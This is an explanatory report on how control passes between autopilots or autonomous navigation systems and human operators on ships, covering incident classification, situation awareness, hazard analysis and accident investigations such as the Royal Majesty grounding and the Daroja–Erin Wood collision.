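# Transitions between automated and human control on ships: incident types, handover timing and situation awareness

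## How ships divide control between automation and people

On most large ships, an autopilot steers for much of the voyage while an officer on the bridge watches the traffic and takes over when necessary. Newer systems also detect other vessels and steer around them, and on some ships the person who would take over sits in a control room ashore. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, calls such a vessel a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), meaning one that can, to a varying degree, operate without human interaction.

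In nearly every design for an autonomous ship, people still do part of the work. The operator is the person responsible for supervising or controlling the ship, from the bridge or from a remote operations centre. Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, describe these centres as shore-based facilities whose staff monitor automated ships and, in some situations, control them remotely. Control therefore passes between the automation and the operator during a voyage. In a handover, the automation starts the transfer by alerting the operator. In a takeover, the operator takes control without being prompted, and in a hand-back, the operator returns control to the automation. Any of these transfers can go wrong. Most of the accident evidence comes from crewed ships with autopilots or similar systems, because few autonomous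 ships have sailed yet.

### From holding a heading to avoiding a collision

An autopilot keeps a ship on the heading the officer sets, moving the rudder when the compass shows that the bow has swung away. IMO's *Adoption of New Amended Performance Standards* (1996) contains the standard for these devices, which it calls heading control systems. They may make turns at a preset radius or rate, but only a deliberate act by the crew may change the preset heading, and an alarm must sound when the ship's heading differs from it by more than a set limit. Neither the steering nor the alarm uses the ship's position, so wind or current can push the ship sideways towards a shoal without triggering the alarm if the bow stays on the set heading.

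A track control system corrects for drift by adjusting the heading to keep the ship on a line over the ground. The operator still has to draw a line that runs clear of the rocks and respond to any vessel that crosses it. Under the IMO standard, when a ship changes from track control to heading control, its current heading becomes the new preset heading, so it will continue straight at the next bend in its route unless somebody turns it.

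The 2002 text of *SOLAS V on safety of navigation*, the navigation chapter of the main international treaty on safety at sea, requires every ship of 10,000 gross tonnage or more to carry one of these systems or an equivalent. When a ship uses one in heavy traffic, poor visibility or any other hazardous situation, the crew must be able to establish manual steering immediately, and the officer of the watch must have a qualified helmsperson ready to take the wheel. The IMO equipment standard requires a single control to complete the change-over within three seconds, at any rudder position and even after the automatic system fails. This limit does not include the time a person needs to work out how to steer.

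Vessels that drill or lay cable often have to stay in place in open water without an anchor. A dynamic positioning system holds them there with thrusters, which can push the hull sideways as well as ahead and astern. IMO's *Guidelines for Vessels and Units with Dynamic Positioning (DP) Systems* (2017) cover vessels that automatically keep a position, a heading or both, whether at a fixed spot, relative to another object or along a predetermined track. Joystick mode is between manual and automatic control. The operator moves the vessel by hand, while the system may still hold the heading.

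The guidelines divide the equipment into three classes according to the faults it must withstand without the vessel losing position. A class 1 vessel may lose position after a single fault. A class 2 vessel must hold position after a single fault in any active component, such as a generator or a thruster, and a class 3 vessel must also do so after fire or flooding in any one watertight compartment. For classes 2 and 3, IMO also treats a single inadvertent act, such as a slip by the operator, as a fault if it is reasonably probable. The operator chooses the mode, watches the surroundings and decides when to stop the work.

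An autonomous navigation system also keeps a lookout for other ships, which none of these systems does. *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) splits navigation in sheltered water into three tasks: controlling track and speed, detecting and classifying objects, and avoiding obstacles. In the paper's example, an automated controller runs the ship in normal traffic. When traffic becomes too dense, the controller sends a request to an operator ashore and keeps steering until the operator takes control. If the situation worsens before then, the ship can stop and hold its position. The operator also handles berthing.

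Rødseth and colleagues also explain why shipping expects to keep an operator while the car industry aims to do without a driver. A large ship costs so much, and can do so much damage, that a staffed control room is worth the money. Ships move slowly and have space, which gives an operator time to understand the situation. Engineers can model rocks, weather and visibility, but nobody can predict for certain what the person at the helm of another ship will do in a complicated encounter. The argument from time and space is strongest on the open ocean and weaker in coastal waters, where most of the autonomous ships built so far operate.

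### When an automatic device counts as autonomous

People in the field have argued for years over whether "automatic" and "autonomous" mean different things. The International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary *Ships and marine technology* (ISO/TS 23860, 2022) defines them separately. Automatic equipment "can function without human control" under specified conditions. The definition of autonomous equipment is stricter, requiring that it be "designed and verified to be controlled by automation, without human assistance" under certain conditions. The same machinery may fit either definition, depending on whether people have grounds to let it run unassisted.

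Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, classify an ordinary autopilot by whether the operator has to supervise it, even though it moves the rudder in the same way in every case. On an empty sea, where the operator knows that the ship cannot hit anything for a sufficient time ahead, they count the autopilot as autonomous. In waters with obstacles it is only automatic, because the operator has to keep judging whether it is still safe and step in when it is not. If it is connected to an anti-collision radar that alerts the operator in good time before any danger, it is autonomous again until the alert.

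The empty-sea case fits the ISO definition rather poorly, because nobody has verified the autopilot for that stretch of water. An officer has looked ahead and judged it clear, and no alarm will sound if the officer is wrong. Rødseth and Wennersberg admit that their examples are somewhat ambiguous. The radar case is stronger because engineers can test whether the alert comes early enough, as an autonomous ship requires.

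Rødseth and Wennersberg argue that a function is either autonomous under given conditions or not, with no degrees in between. IMO had used four degrees when it reviewed its rules for MASS, ranging from a crewed ship with some automated functions, through remotely controlled ships with and without seafarers on board, to a fully autonomous ship. They object that the crew's location changes only how long a person needs to respond, not whether a function is autonomous. A single level for a whole ship also hides differences between its functions. Fire protection may have to run unattended for an entire voyage, while navigation can run unattended only where the anti-collision system reliably detects trouble in time.

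ISO likewise advises against using "autonomous" without stating the process, period or conditions it refers to. Car engineers and the commission that regulates navigation on the Rhine have gone further and replaced the word with "automation". At sea, the ISO wording seems to be gaining acceptance. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* reports a very similar test in the draft of the MASS Code, the non-mandatory code for cargo ships. The code applies from 1 July 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*.

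### The operational envelope and the operator's modes

When a ship's autonomy depends on conditions, its designers have to define an operational envelope, which sets out the conditions in which the ship system is meant to operate and who controls what in each. ISO's list of conditions includes the fairway, the weather, the state of the ship and the traffic. The envelope also includes tolerable events, such as heavy weather, equipment failures, reduced communications or operator errors, if the designers have prepared a response that keeps the ship inside the envelope.

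The idea of a ship's envelope comes from the car industry's "operational design domain", which covers only the conditions in which the driving automation works. The ship version also covers the parts of the voyage that people handle. A ship therefore stays within its envelope when traffic gets heavier and an operator takes control as planned. Rødseth and Wennersberg regard this transfer as a designed feature of the system.

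Rødseth and colleagues divide a return voyage between the Norwegian towns of Orkanger and Trondheim into 20 legs and port operations. They reduce these to six general situations and assign responsibility for energy production, cargo handling and navigation across them. For each function, the assignments must cover every state the ship can be in without overlapping, so that responsibility is never missing or unclear.

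A ship that can no longer stay inside its envelope should enter a fallback state that its designers have prepared, such as holding position. ISO asks only that this state should not create an intolerable risk. Other texts use the term "minimum risk condition", but Rødseth and Wennersberg point out that the risk is generally not the lowest possible. For instance, a ship at sea with a stopped engine may have no fully safe state to enter.

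Operators, for their part, can be involved to very different extents, and ISO distinguishes four operator control modes:

- In monitoring, the operator observes and does nothing that affects a necessary process, though he or she may adjust a camera or an external light.
- In strategic control, the operator issues instructions for a whole fleet, much like the standing orders that a master leaves for the officers of a conventional ship.
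- In tactical control, the operator changes what the automation is aiming for, such as the destination or the minimum distance at which the ship must pass others, and the automation works out the route or manoeuvre.
- In direct control, the operator sets a specific function or value, for example by moving a waypoint or overriding which generator is on standby.

Direct control therefore includes more than steering by hand. An operator ashore who moves one waypoint is exercising direct control, even though the automation may continue to steer. Rødseth and Wennersberg warn against treating such modes as levels of autonomy, because the modes describe how a person acts when responsible for control. In their account, only monitoring also occurs during autonomous operation. Human control is harder to distinguish from autonomous operation in tactical control, where the operator chooses a passing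 distance and the automation carries out the avoidance manoeuvre.

### Situation awareness and the operator out of the loop

An operator who takes control has to know what is going on, which researchers call situation awareness. *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships* (Porathe, 2022) quotes Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of the surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future.

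Suppose a ship is approaching from the port side, an example Porathe also uses. An officer who has noticed its lights or radar echo has reached the level of perception, which is the most that an alarm alone can provide. Comprehension means understanding that the collision regulations require the other ship to give way and that it has not begun to. Projection means foreseeing that the two ships will come dangerously close if neither turns, and that the officer's own ship may soon have to act alone.

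Operators fall out of the loop when they lose this awareness while the automation is in control. Porathe describes how the attention of someone monitoring automation that works well gradually drifts to other things. This does little harm as long as the automation keeps working. When it fails, or encounters a problem its designers did not foresee, the operator may be slow to notice and may then need considerable time to understand what is wrong.

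In a 1995 paper that Porathe summarises, Endsley and Esin Kiris trace the loss of situation awareness to three mechanisms. First, people who watch a reliable system become complacent, so their vigilance drops. Second, the operator's role becomes passive. Officers build up a picture of the traffic by plotting each ship and choosing each turn, and they may not do so when they only watch the automation do that work. Third, the feedback changes. An officer on the bridge feels the ship roll and hears the engine, while an operator ashore has only what the designers put on the screen. Poor feedback is the easiest of the three to remedy, through better displays.

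Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* describes a study in which Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik analysed open-ended answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships. One respondent wrote that crews grow less alert because they expect the system to warn them about everything. Many worried most about losing their own skills, which surprised Aalberg. These are opinions rather than measurements of performance, but they come from people who work with bridge automation every day.

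Designers have proposed two remedies. MUNIN, a European research project on uncrewed ships that ran from 2012 to 2015, tried to keep operators in the loop through scheduled checks. Porathe, who worked on its control centre, explains that each operator would spend ten minutes of every hour virtually aboard each of six ships. Rødseth and Wennersberg propose instead that operators be free to do other things until the automation calls them, provided it can keep the ship safe for longer than they need to respond. Both remedies have weaknesses. The MUNIN schedule leaves each ship unvisited for 50 minutes of every hour, and, as Porathe notes, no alert comes if the system has not detected that a situation is developing.

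### What sails today

The best-known autonomous ship project is the *Yara Birkeland*, a Norwegian container ship. The fertiliser company Yara and the technology group Kongsberg announced the building contract in 2017, and Rødseth and colleagues call it the first commercial contract for an autonomous ship. In 2023 Rødseth and Wennersberg listed the ship and the vessels of the Norwegian grocery group ASKO among projects restricted to defined areas of national, relatively sheltered waters. Restricting where a ship may sail does not determine how many people are on board, so neither project is proof that cargo ships now run uncrewed.

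The Norwegian Public Roads Administration has required new autonomous ferries on the Lavik–Oppedal crossing to run with minimal human intervention from autumn 2026, according to Norwegian SciTech News. It set this requirement before the service began, so this does not show how the ferries sail in practice.

Some offshore companies already run vessels with no one on board. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, Haagensen (2026), an executive at the marine data company Ocean Infinity, describes coastal surveillance in the Middle East by several uncrewed vessels at a time, with operators in an onshore control centre who monitor them and intervene when required. The company's large survey operations still have people at sea, but fewer of them, and staff ashore control some of the survey equipment and process the data. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes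 it Possible to be a Mariner*, reports on an onshore bridge at Kongsberg Maritime whose crew can also monitor several vessels at once. Haagensen is describing his own company's business, but he acknowledges a drawback of working this way, which is that engineers have to design the recovery from a failure in advance when nobody is near enough to step in physically.

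## Six types of incident and what the classification explains

Engineers need to know what can go wrong before they can design a way to recover from it. *At least as safe as manned shipping?* (Porathe, Hoem and colleagues, 2018) sorts incidents on ships where people and automation share control into six types, based on who was in control and whether control was being transferred.

### How the types arise

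The classification starts from the dynamic navigation task (DNT), which is everything a ship has to do to navigate. The name follows a similar term in the car industry. The "control system DNT" is the part the automation can manage alone, and the "operator exclusive DNT" is the part that needs a person because the automation cannot resolve the problem. On a ship with an ordinary autopilot, nearly all of the task falls to the operator. According to the paper, most uncrewed ships with an operator ashore will probably have "constrained autonomy". Their automation solves standard problems within fixed limits, such as a maximum speed or a maximum distance from the planned track, and calls the operator when it would have to exceed them.

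An error can occur in either the automation's share of the task or the operator's. An automation fault is a purely technical error, whether a component has failed or the designers have configured the system badly. An operator error is a person's mistake in the part of the task that the automation does not handle. Even if fatigue or a poor display contributed to the mistake, the incident is still classified as operator error.

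Incidents can also occur when control is transferred. A handover must be fast enough, and the operator must understand the reason for it in order to decide correctly. The authors think hand-back incidents are probably less common, though the operator must switch the automation on at the right time and with the right settings. Entering a fallback state is also risky, and designers find it hard to define when a ship should do so. In the remaining type, wrong intervention, an operator interferes with an automatic process that would have worked without help.

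Porathe and colleagues mention both a timing problem and an awareness problem only for the handover, but their definitions of the other types also imply both.

| Type | Original term | Timing problem | Awareness problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation fault | Errors in control system DNT | The fault may endanger the ship before anyone can react | The operator may not know that a sensor or program is wrong, especially if no alarm sounds |
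| Operator error | Errors in operator exclusive DNT | The operator acts too late or not at all | The operator has misread the situation or stopped following it |
| Handover | Transition from control system to operator exclusive DNT | The operator must be ready before the automation can no longer cope | The operator must learn why the alert came and what is around the ship |
| Wrong intervention | Operator intervention in control system DNT | The operator acts before the automation has finished a manoeuvre that would have worked | The operator does not know what the automation is doing or about to do |
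| Hand-back | Transition from operator exclusive to control system DNT | The operator switches the automation on too early or too late | The operator may overlook an outdated setting, or believe that the automation is on when it is off |
| Entry into a fallback state | Transition to DNT fallback | The ship stops needlessly, or too late to stop safely | The operator or the automation must know whether the fallback state is safe in that place |

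The classification also applies to crewed ships. Porathe and colleagues expect transfers of control on today's ships to be a good guide to how the problem will develop as autonomy increases, which is a reason to study accidents on ships with autopilots. The comparison is weakest for situation awareness, because an operator ashore depends on cameras and sensors that may themselves be the problem.

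### A kayak in the Brevik strait

The 2018 paper opens with an invented incident. On a calm October afternoon, a child in a kayak is slowly crossing the 200-metre-wide Brevik strait in southern Norway. An oil tanker is approaching from one side, and an autonomous container shuttle from the other at 6 knots. Two water scooters race around the kayak, and it capsizes in the tanker's path. A traffic operator, who watches the strait from a tower and advises ships by radio, warns the tanker. Its crew slow down and steer to avoid the kayak, but they cannot reverse, and they expect to pass very close to the shuttle.

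The shuttle does not slow down. When its remote operator finally answers the radio, he says he was on a coffee break. The sun has blinded both cameras, and the radar shows only the bridge. The story ends with the shuttle about 100 metres from the kayak and the turning tanker.

The story shows how quickly one type of incident can lead to another, although Porathe and colleagues do not sort it into their six types. It begins with an automation fault, when the sensors cannot pick out a kayak against the sun and under a bridge. No other system on board detects the failure, so the automation sends no alert and the handover never starts. The remote operator has to hear of the danger from somebody else. At 6 knots the shuttle covers 100 metres in about half a minute, and he must spend part of that time working out a scene that his screens do not show. His coffee break is an operator error if his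 job was to watch continuously, but the designers made the mistake if they meant him to be free until an alert came.

The other types depend on what happens next. The traffic operator has told him to stop immediately. Stopping might be the shuttle's fallback state, but in this strait it could leave the ship in front of a tanker that cannot reverse. If instead the cameras recover in the shadow of the bridge and the automation starts to turn away, an operator who has not noticed might steer the other way and cancel the manoeuvre, which would be a wrong intervention. If everyone gets through safely, he may hand control back while the sun is still low enough to blind the cameras again.

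An investigator could file such an accident under several types, and the classification has no rule for choosing between them. Operator errors and handovers are especially hard to separate. Someone who takes control without understanding the traffic well and then turns the wrong way has made an operator error, but the handover led to it. To classify an accident as a wrong intervention, the investigator has to show that the automation would have coped, which is difficult if the operator switched it off first.

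Any count of accidents by type would therefore depend on how investigators settled these cases. Porathe and colleagues give no count. They derived the types from reasoning about how people and automation divide the task, and they write only that "one may argue" that most incidents belong to one of the types.

### Whether automation makes shipping safer overall

Much of the safety case for autonomous ships rests on figures for human error. Porathe and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which human error contributed to 96 of 100 marine casualties, and a study of 6,091 major accident claims that attributed 62% to human error. Neither figure measures how many accidents automation would prevent, because an error can be one of several causes, and safety researchers now tend to see error as the result of poor design, planning or procedures. Accident figures also omit voyages on which someone noticed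 a problem and corrected it.

The paper therefore compares three groups of incidents. The first is the accidents that automation should prevent, because it does not tire or lose concentration. In 2015, for example, two ships collided off Scotland after converging for almost two hours in excellent visibility, apparently because neither officer had noticed the other ship. The second group is the accidents that crews now avert, some of which would happen on a ship with nobody aboard. The third is new kinds of accident that new technology will cause. Autonomous ships will be safer only if the accidents they prevent outweigh the other two groups together, and statistics exist only for the accidents that happen now.

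The safety standard that autonomous ships have to beat is also rising. Worldwide, total losses of ships fell from 225 in 1980 to 33 in 2016, even though the main cargo fleet almost tripled in the last 20 years of that period. Porathe and colleagues attribute much of the decline to automation, particularly satellite positioning and track control. An autonomous ship therefore has to outperform a crew that already has these aids.

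Their example of an accident averted by a crew dates from 1991. The tanker *Tarnfjord*, whose name they reuse in the Brevik story, was carrying 20,000 tonnes of gas oil through a winding Scandinavian archipelago when it met the ferry *Wellamo*, with almost 1,000 people on board. The tanker's crew applied starboard rudder for a bend, but the rudder went to port, and the ship began to turn a few hundred metres in front of the ferry. The captain reversed the engine, realised this would not stop the turn, and radioed the ferry to report a steering breakdown and ask to pass starboard to starboard. The ferry responded promptly, but by making a full circle to starboard, and the ships passed 20 to 30 metres apart. Swedish investigators calculated that a collision would have been unavoidable if the ferry had acted 30 to 60 seconds later.

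An automatic system might have detected the rudder's wrong movement faster than the captain did. The radio call would have been harder to automate, since two captains had to understand an unexpected situation within seconds and one of them improvised. Porathe and colleagues ask what would have happened if one or both ships had been autonomous, but do not claim to know.

They found almost no statistics on such recoveries at sea, so they cite a US Air Force study of 681 in-flight emergencies to suggest how common recoveries may be. In that study, crews recovered 659 times and pilots made only 10 errors. These figures come from military aircraft with the crew on board, so they cannot give a rate for ships, but they show how badly a record of errors alone can misrepresent what crews contribute.

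Some recoveries also require someone on board to work on the machinery by hand. The *Matthew Flinders III* lost steering off Tasmania in July 2025 when a feedback failure in the autopilot system locked both rudders hard to port, according to *Mixed cargo vessel lost steering in Bass Strait after mechanical failure* by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2026). The crew disconnected the steering gear and centred the rudders manually, then used the main engines to regain some steering. An operator ashore might have been able to control the engines, but could not have disconnected the gear.

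Hoem, Fjørtoft and Rødseth (2019), in *Addressing the Accidental Risks of Maritime Transportation*, apply the three groups to an uncrewed cargo ship with a control centre ashore. They judge whether each feature of such a ship raises, lowers or leaves unchanged the risk in each group. For instance, they expect greater reliance on sensors and software to add new accidents but reduce today's. They expect it to have no net effect on the accidents that crews now avert, because operators ashore can still step in. However, when they discuss the control centre, they expect more of these accidents, because its staff cannot inspect the ship. These are all expert judgements without numbers, and the last two are hard to reconcile.

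The European Maritime Safety Agency figures that Hoem and colleagues use also suggest what the balance of risk may depend on. Of 1,645 accidental events that the agency analysed for 2011 to 2017, it attributed 58% to human error and 25% to equipment failure. To guard against equipment failure, a ship without engineers needs extra backup systems and machinery that runs longer without maintenance. Even without better navigation, a ship with nobody aboard removes most of the exposure to occupational accidents, such as falls and blows from objects, which accounted for 43% of the 683 deaths recorded from 2012 to 2017.

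Hoem and colleagues also discuss a 2017 study by Krzysztof Wróbel and colleagues, who examined 100 accident reports and judged that uncrewed ships would have fewer collisions and groundings, but that damage would be harder to assess and control. Hoem and colleagues point out that the study imagined existing ships with the crew removed, whereas designers would build an uncrewed ship differently.

### Hazard analysis by unsafe control actions

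Many safety studies of autonomous ships use a different method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson introduced. It allows for accidents in which no component has failed. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. For each command, they ask what would happen if the controller did not give it, gave it when it was harmful, or gave it too early, too late or in the wrong order. For a continuous command, such as holding a rudder angle, they also ask what would happen if it lasted too long or ended too soon. Finally, they look for causes, which may include a delayed signal or a controller's false belief about the ship's state.

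*STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship* (Park and Kim, 2025) applies STPA to a ship in a degraded state, in which one system has left the conditions it was designed for but the ship as a whole is still within its operational envelope. The paper lists 31 unsafe control actions and derives 92 scenarios that could end in a loss, drawing on expert workshops, past incidents and IMO documents. The 92 scenarios represent fewer separate dangers because some of them repeat. A blocked emergency stop appears under both navigation and cybersecurity, and the four scenarios for failed backup sensors repeat those for failed backup propulsion.

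Several of the unsafe actions that Park and Kim describe fit the six types easily. A system that detects an obstacle where there is none has an automation fault, and a remote operator who responds too late in an emergency may have had too little time for the handover. Others do not fit, because the 2018 classification assumes one operator and one automated system. Park and Kim's diagram includes people on board as well as ashore, so they can describe a remote operator who overrides a correct manoeuvre by the crew, or a crew that wrongly cancels an emergency stop ordered from the remote operations centre. They also consider an intruder who sends false commands. Another of their examples is a ship that stays in a fail-safe mode longer than necessary after its connection returns, which does not fit because the six types cover entering a fallback state but not leaving it.

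STPA can also identify cases where an operator tries to intervene and cannot. In *Safety Analysis of Human Machine Interactions*, Hasbullah and Theotokatos (2025) include an operator whose interface does not permit an override, which could lead to a collision. The 2018 classification includes intervention as a type of incident only when the operator should have left the automation alone. Hasbullah and Theotokatos acknowledge that they relied on secondary data, so they identify a possibility that designers should check but do not show how often it occurs.

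None of Park and Kim's 31 unsafe actions concerns an operator who returns control to the automation at the wrong moment or with the wrong settings. The likely reason is that the diagram shows who commands what but not how this changes during a voyage. Their categories of command cover navigation, propulsion, sensors, communication, security and human interaction, and none is specifically about transferring control. The six types include the hand-back, so an analyst who starts from them has to consider it.

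It is less clear how well STPA deals with situation awareness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships*, argue that it detects problems in a task but not the deeper problems in a person's thinking. They cite the 2018 paper for this, although that paper does not discuss STPA. The criticism is also a little too strong, since STPA includes checking whether a controller had a false picture of the ship, though it is less helpful in explaining why a competent person formed one.

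To fill this gap, Zhang and colleagues combine STPA with a classification of human error developed outside shipping. In their hypothetical worked example, an operator gives a collision-avoidance command too late. They trace the delay to a cluttered display that overloaded the operator with information, then to inadequate simulator training and poor workload monitoring, and finally to a company that put throughput ahead of control-centre design and fatigue management. In the full analysis, they and a panel of five experts identified 27 unsafe control actions and 42 causal factors. The method gives no probabilities, so it cannot show whether automation would prevent more accidents than it causes.

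Both approaches also depend on what the analysts think to include. Park and Kim acknowledge that STPA may miss events outside the control structure they have drawn. In the Brevik story, only the traffic operator saw the danger in time, and he could stop the shuttle only by calling someone who was away from his desk. The six types do not include the operator, and an analysis could also leave him out.

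Analysts can close the gap over hand-backs by treating each transfer as a separate command. They would then ask what happens if the operator believes the automation is steering but never switched it on, switches it on in traffic it cannot handle, or switches it on before entering the new route. The question about duration applies to the period when the operator and the automation share control, not to a single switch. If the automation stops steering before the operator starts, nobody is steering the ship.

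## Faults in the automation and errors by the person in control

An automation fault or an operator error can cause an accident without any transfer of control. When the automation is at fault, the operator's chance of preventing the accident depends mainly on whether anything reveals the fault in time.

### Announced, silent and design faults

Some systems detect their own faults and alert the operator. The passenger ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground off Massachusetts in 1995, had often had such faults. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the ship's satellite (GPS) position would become unreliable for a few minutes, the map on the radar screen would jump about, and an alarm would usually sound. The officers had learned by trial and error to switch the autopilot to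 holding a course before acknowledging the alarm, because otherwise the autopilot accepted the false position. They then waited for the signal to recover.

Even an obvious fault can put a ship aground if nobody is there to notice it. The NTSB also investigated the *Sage Catherine Lane*, whose captain left the wheelhouse with the autopilot on in a narrow entrance channel with two jetties and other traffic. The autopilot failed and turned the rudder to port, and the vessel grounded. The NTSB concluded that the captain could have taken control if he had stayed in the wheelhouse.

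Other faults trigger no alert, and the automation carries on as normal. These are the worst for the operator, who has to notice the problem without any prompt to take over, while the automation may steer towards danger for hours. The displays can make the problem harder to notice because they often use the same data as the automation. If the measured position is wrong, the autopilot steers by it and the screen shows the ship exactly on its track.

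A design or configuration error can exist even when every component works as its maker intended. For example, two devices may treat the same data differently, or an alarm's limit may be set too low for the alarm ever to trigger. Such an error can be harmless for years until another failure exposes it, and it is often why a fault is silent. On the *Royal Majesty*, a loose cable started the trouble, but design errors kept the officers from learning of it.

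### How the *Royal Majesty* went off course

The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Before departure, the navigator had tested the equipment and judged its condition "perfect". At about 12:52, the cable to the GPS antenna began to separate from its connector, interrupting the signal. The signal returned briefly, but at about 13:12 the receiver lost the satellites for the rest of the voyage. The cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where people sometimes walked, but the NTSB could not establish what had damaged it.

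The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading, with no correction for wind or current. It signalled the change by chirping for one second, showing the letters SOL and DR on a small screen and marking its data as invalid. However, the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, so the officers on watch probably could not hear it, and the installer had not connected its external alarm.

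The autopilot did not read the "invalid" mark. Its manufacturer, STN Atlas, had expected a GPS receiver that had lost its satellite signal to send blank fields, stop transmitting or repeat the same position. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had designed it to keep sending positions labelled as GPS data and assumed that other equipment would check whether they were valid. The industry's data standard had no clear way to report that such a receiver was using dead reckoning. The autopilot therefore treated the estimates as real positions and no longer corrected for drift. The NTSB blamed the gap in the standard, but also held that STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to read the mark.

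Another safeguard failed. The autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if the GPS receiver's position differed from it by more than 200 metres, so a poor satellite signal that made the GPS position jump set off the alarm. When the receiver lost the signal completely, it too used dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings, so the two positions stayed almost identical and no alarm sounded.

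Wind and sea pushed the ship to the west-southwest. It grounded 17 nautical miles off its track, about 33 hours after the receiver lost the satellites, so it had drifted at about half a knot on average. At that rate, it would have been 200 metres off within a quarter of an hour. The ship also carried a working Loran-C receiver, which found the ship's position from radio stations on land, but the autopilot could use only one receiver at a time and did not compare the two. Near Bermuda, the two receivers normally differed by up to a mile, so an alarm that compared them would have needed a wider limit there to avoid false alarms. Even so, the ship would have been two miles off its track after about four hours.

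### The cues the officers missed

On the evening of 10 June, the crew had several chances to discover the error.

| Time | What happened | How the officers responded |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 to 19:20 | A buoy appeared on radar when and where the chief officer expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably another buoy, about 15 miles away from that one. | Glare hid the buoy, so he could not check it by eye. He told the master that the ship had passed the first buoy. |
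| About 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on the island of Nantucket. | The second officer, now on watch, acknowledged the reports and did nothing. |
| 21:45 and about 22:00 | The master asked whether the second officer had seen the next buoy. | He said that he had, although he had not. |
| Shortly after 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead. | The second officer took no action, and the ship sailed through it. |
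| 22:20 | The ship swerved to port and then sharply to starboard. | The second officer switched to manual steering without knowing what was wrong. |
| 22:25 | The ship grounded on Rose and Crown Shoal. | The master had just seen Nantucket on radar, less than 10 miles away, and ordered hard right rudder too late. |

The second officer had reduced the range of the only radar in use from 12 miles to 6, which kept Nantucket off the screen. The depth alarm could not warn the officers in time because on this voyage it was set to zero, the setting for harbour. They normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel. At that setting, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

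The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required. They took the positions from the GPS receiver, so the chart matched the screen but was not an independent check. The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. The true difference by then must have been many times larger, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

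The NTSB traces these failures to how well the system had worked for three and a half years. The officers had come to rely on the position alarm, which was meant as a backup, and stopped checking the receiver's own status display. They had also seen SOL and DR many times during earlier signal problems and may have learned to ignore them. The map was so convincing that, in the NTSB's phrase, they were "sailing the map display". In its manual, STN Atlas had warned of the possibility that "the navigator loses interest in overseeing a faultlessly functioning system". Fatigue does not explain the failures, as the second officer had slept for about seven hours after his previous watch and napped for two more before this one.

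The *Royal Majesty* accident involved both automation faults and operator errors. The NTSB attributed it to the officers' overreliance on the automation, inadequate training by the cruise line, poor design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on cues that the ship was off course. The ship had a full crew, so the case is only indirect evidence of what might happen on an autonomous ship. An operator ashore with the same equipment would have seen the same false position on the map, and might have had no lookout to report the red lights.

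### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason divided human errors into slips, lapses and mistakes. In a slip, a person intends the right action but carries out the wrong one, such as turning the heading control to port when they mean starboard. In a lapse, the person leaves out an action, often through forgetfulness or distraction. In a mistake, the person does what they intended but has misunderstood the situation.

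People often catch their own slips, because they see at once that the result is not what they wanted. A mistake is harder for the person making it to notice, because everything seems to be going to plan. The *Royal Majesty*'s chief officer made a mistake when he took one buoy for another. Leaving the depth alarm at zero looks like a lapse, although the NTSB did not establish how it happened.

The second officer's false report about the buoy is none of the three, because he knew that he had not seen it. Hoem and colleagues describe a scheme for analysing marine accidents that has a separate category for violations. The scheme also covers working conditions, supervision, management decisions and outside factors such as gaps in legislation, so investigators who use it have to ask why an officer was likely to err as well as what the officer did.

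Monotony and fatigue make lapses more likely, and a tired person may fall asleep. Over-reliance on automation tends to produce mistakes, as it did on the *Royal Majesty*, where officers explained away whatever did not match the screen.

### *Daroja* and *Erin Wood*

On 29 August 2015, the cargo ship *Daroja* and the small fuel tanker *Erin Wood* collided about four nautical miles off Peterhead, Scotland, in good visibility and a smooth sea. Both were on autopilot. The *Report on the investigation of the collision between Daroja and Erin Wood* (2016) by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) attributes the accident to the lack of a proper lookout on either vessel.

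*Daroja*'s chief officer took over the watch alone at 16:00 and scanned the horizon. About 20 minutes later he started on cargo paperwork at the chart table. At 16:46 he answered the telephone and talked for four minutes, then sat in the bridge chair and did nothing for about eight minutes. The chair had not been adjustable since a repair, and from it he could see only sky through the windows ahead. The radar screen in front of him had been showing *Erin Wood* for 52 minutes by the time of the collision at 16:58.

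The skipper of *Erin Wood* checked the traffic on his electronic chart at about 16:20 and found that no ship would pass within one nautical mile. At 16:25 he altered course by about 10 degrees and left the bridge. From the stern he saw a larger ship approaching from behind and assumed it would keep clear. His turn had invalidated the earlier calculation and put the two vessels on a collision course, but he did not check again.

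These findings show that the risk of collision arose only 33 minutes before the collision, and that the skipper did see a ship, though the MAIB could not determine whether it was *Daroja* or another vessel nearby. They correct the 2018 paper on the six types, which describes the ships as converging for almost two hours, apparently unnoticed. The skipper made a mistake, because he looked and drew the wrong conclusion. The collision regulations required *Daroja* to give way, but they also obliged him to act once it was clear that *Daroja* was not doing so. The chief officer's error was closer to a lapse, since he stopped keeping a lookout altogether.

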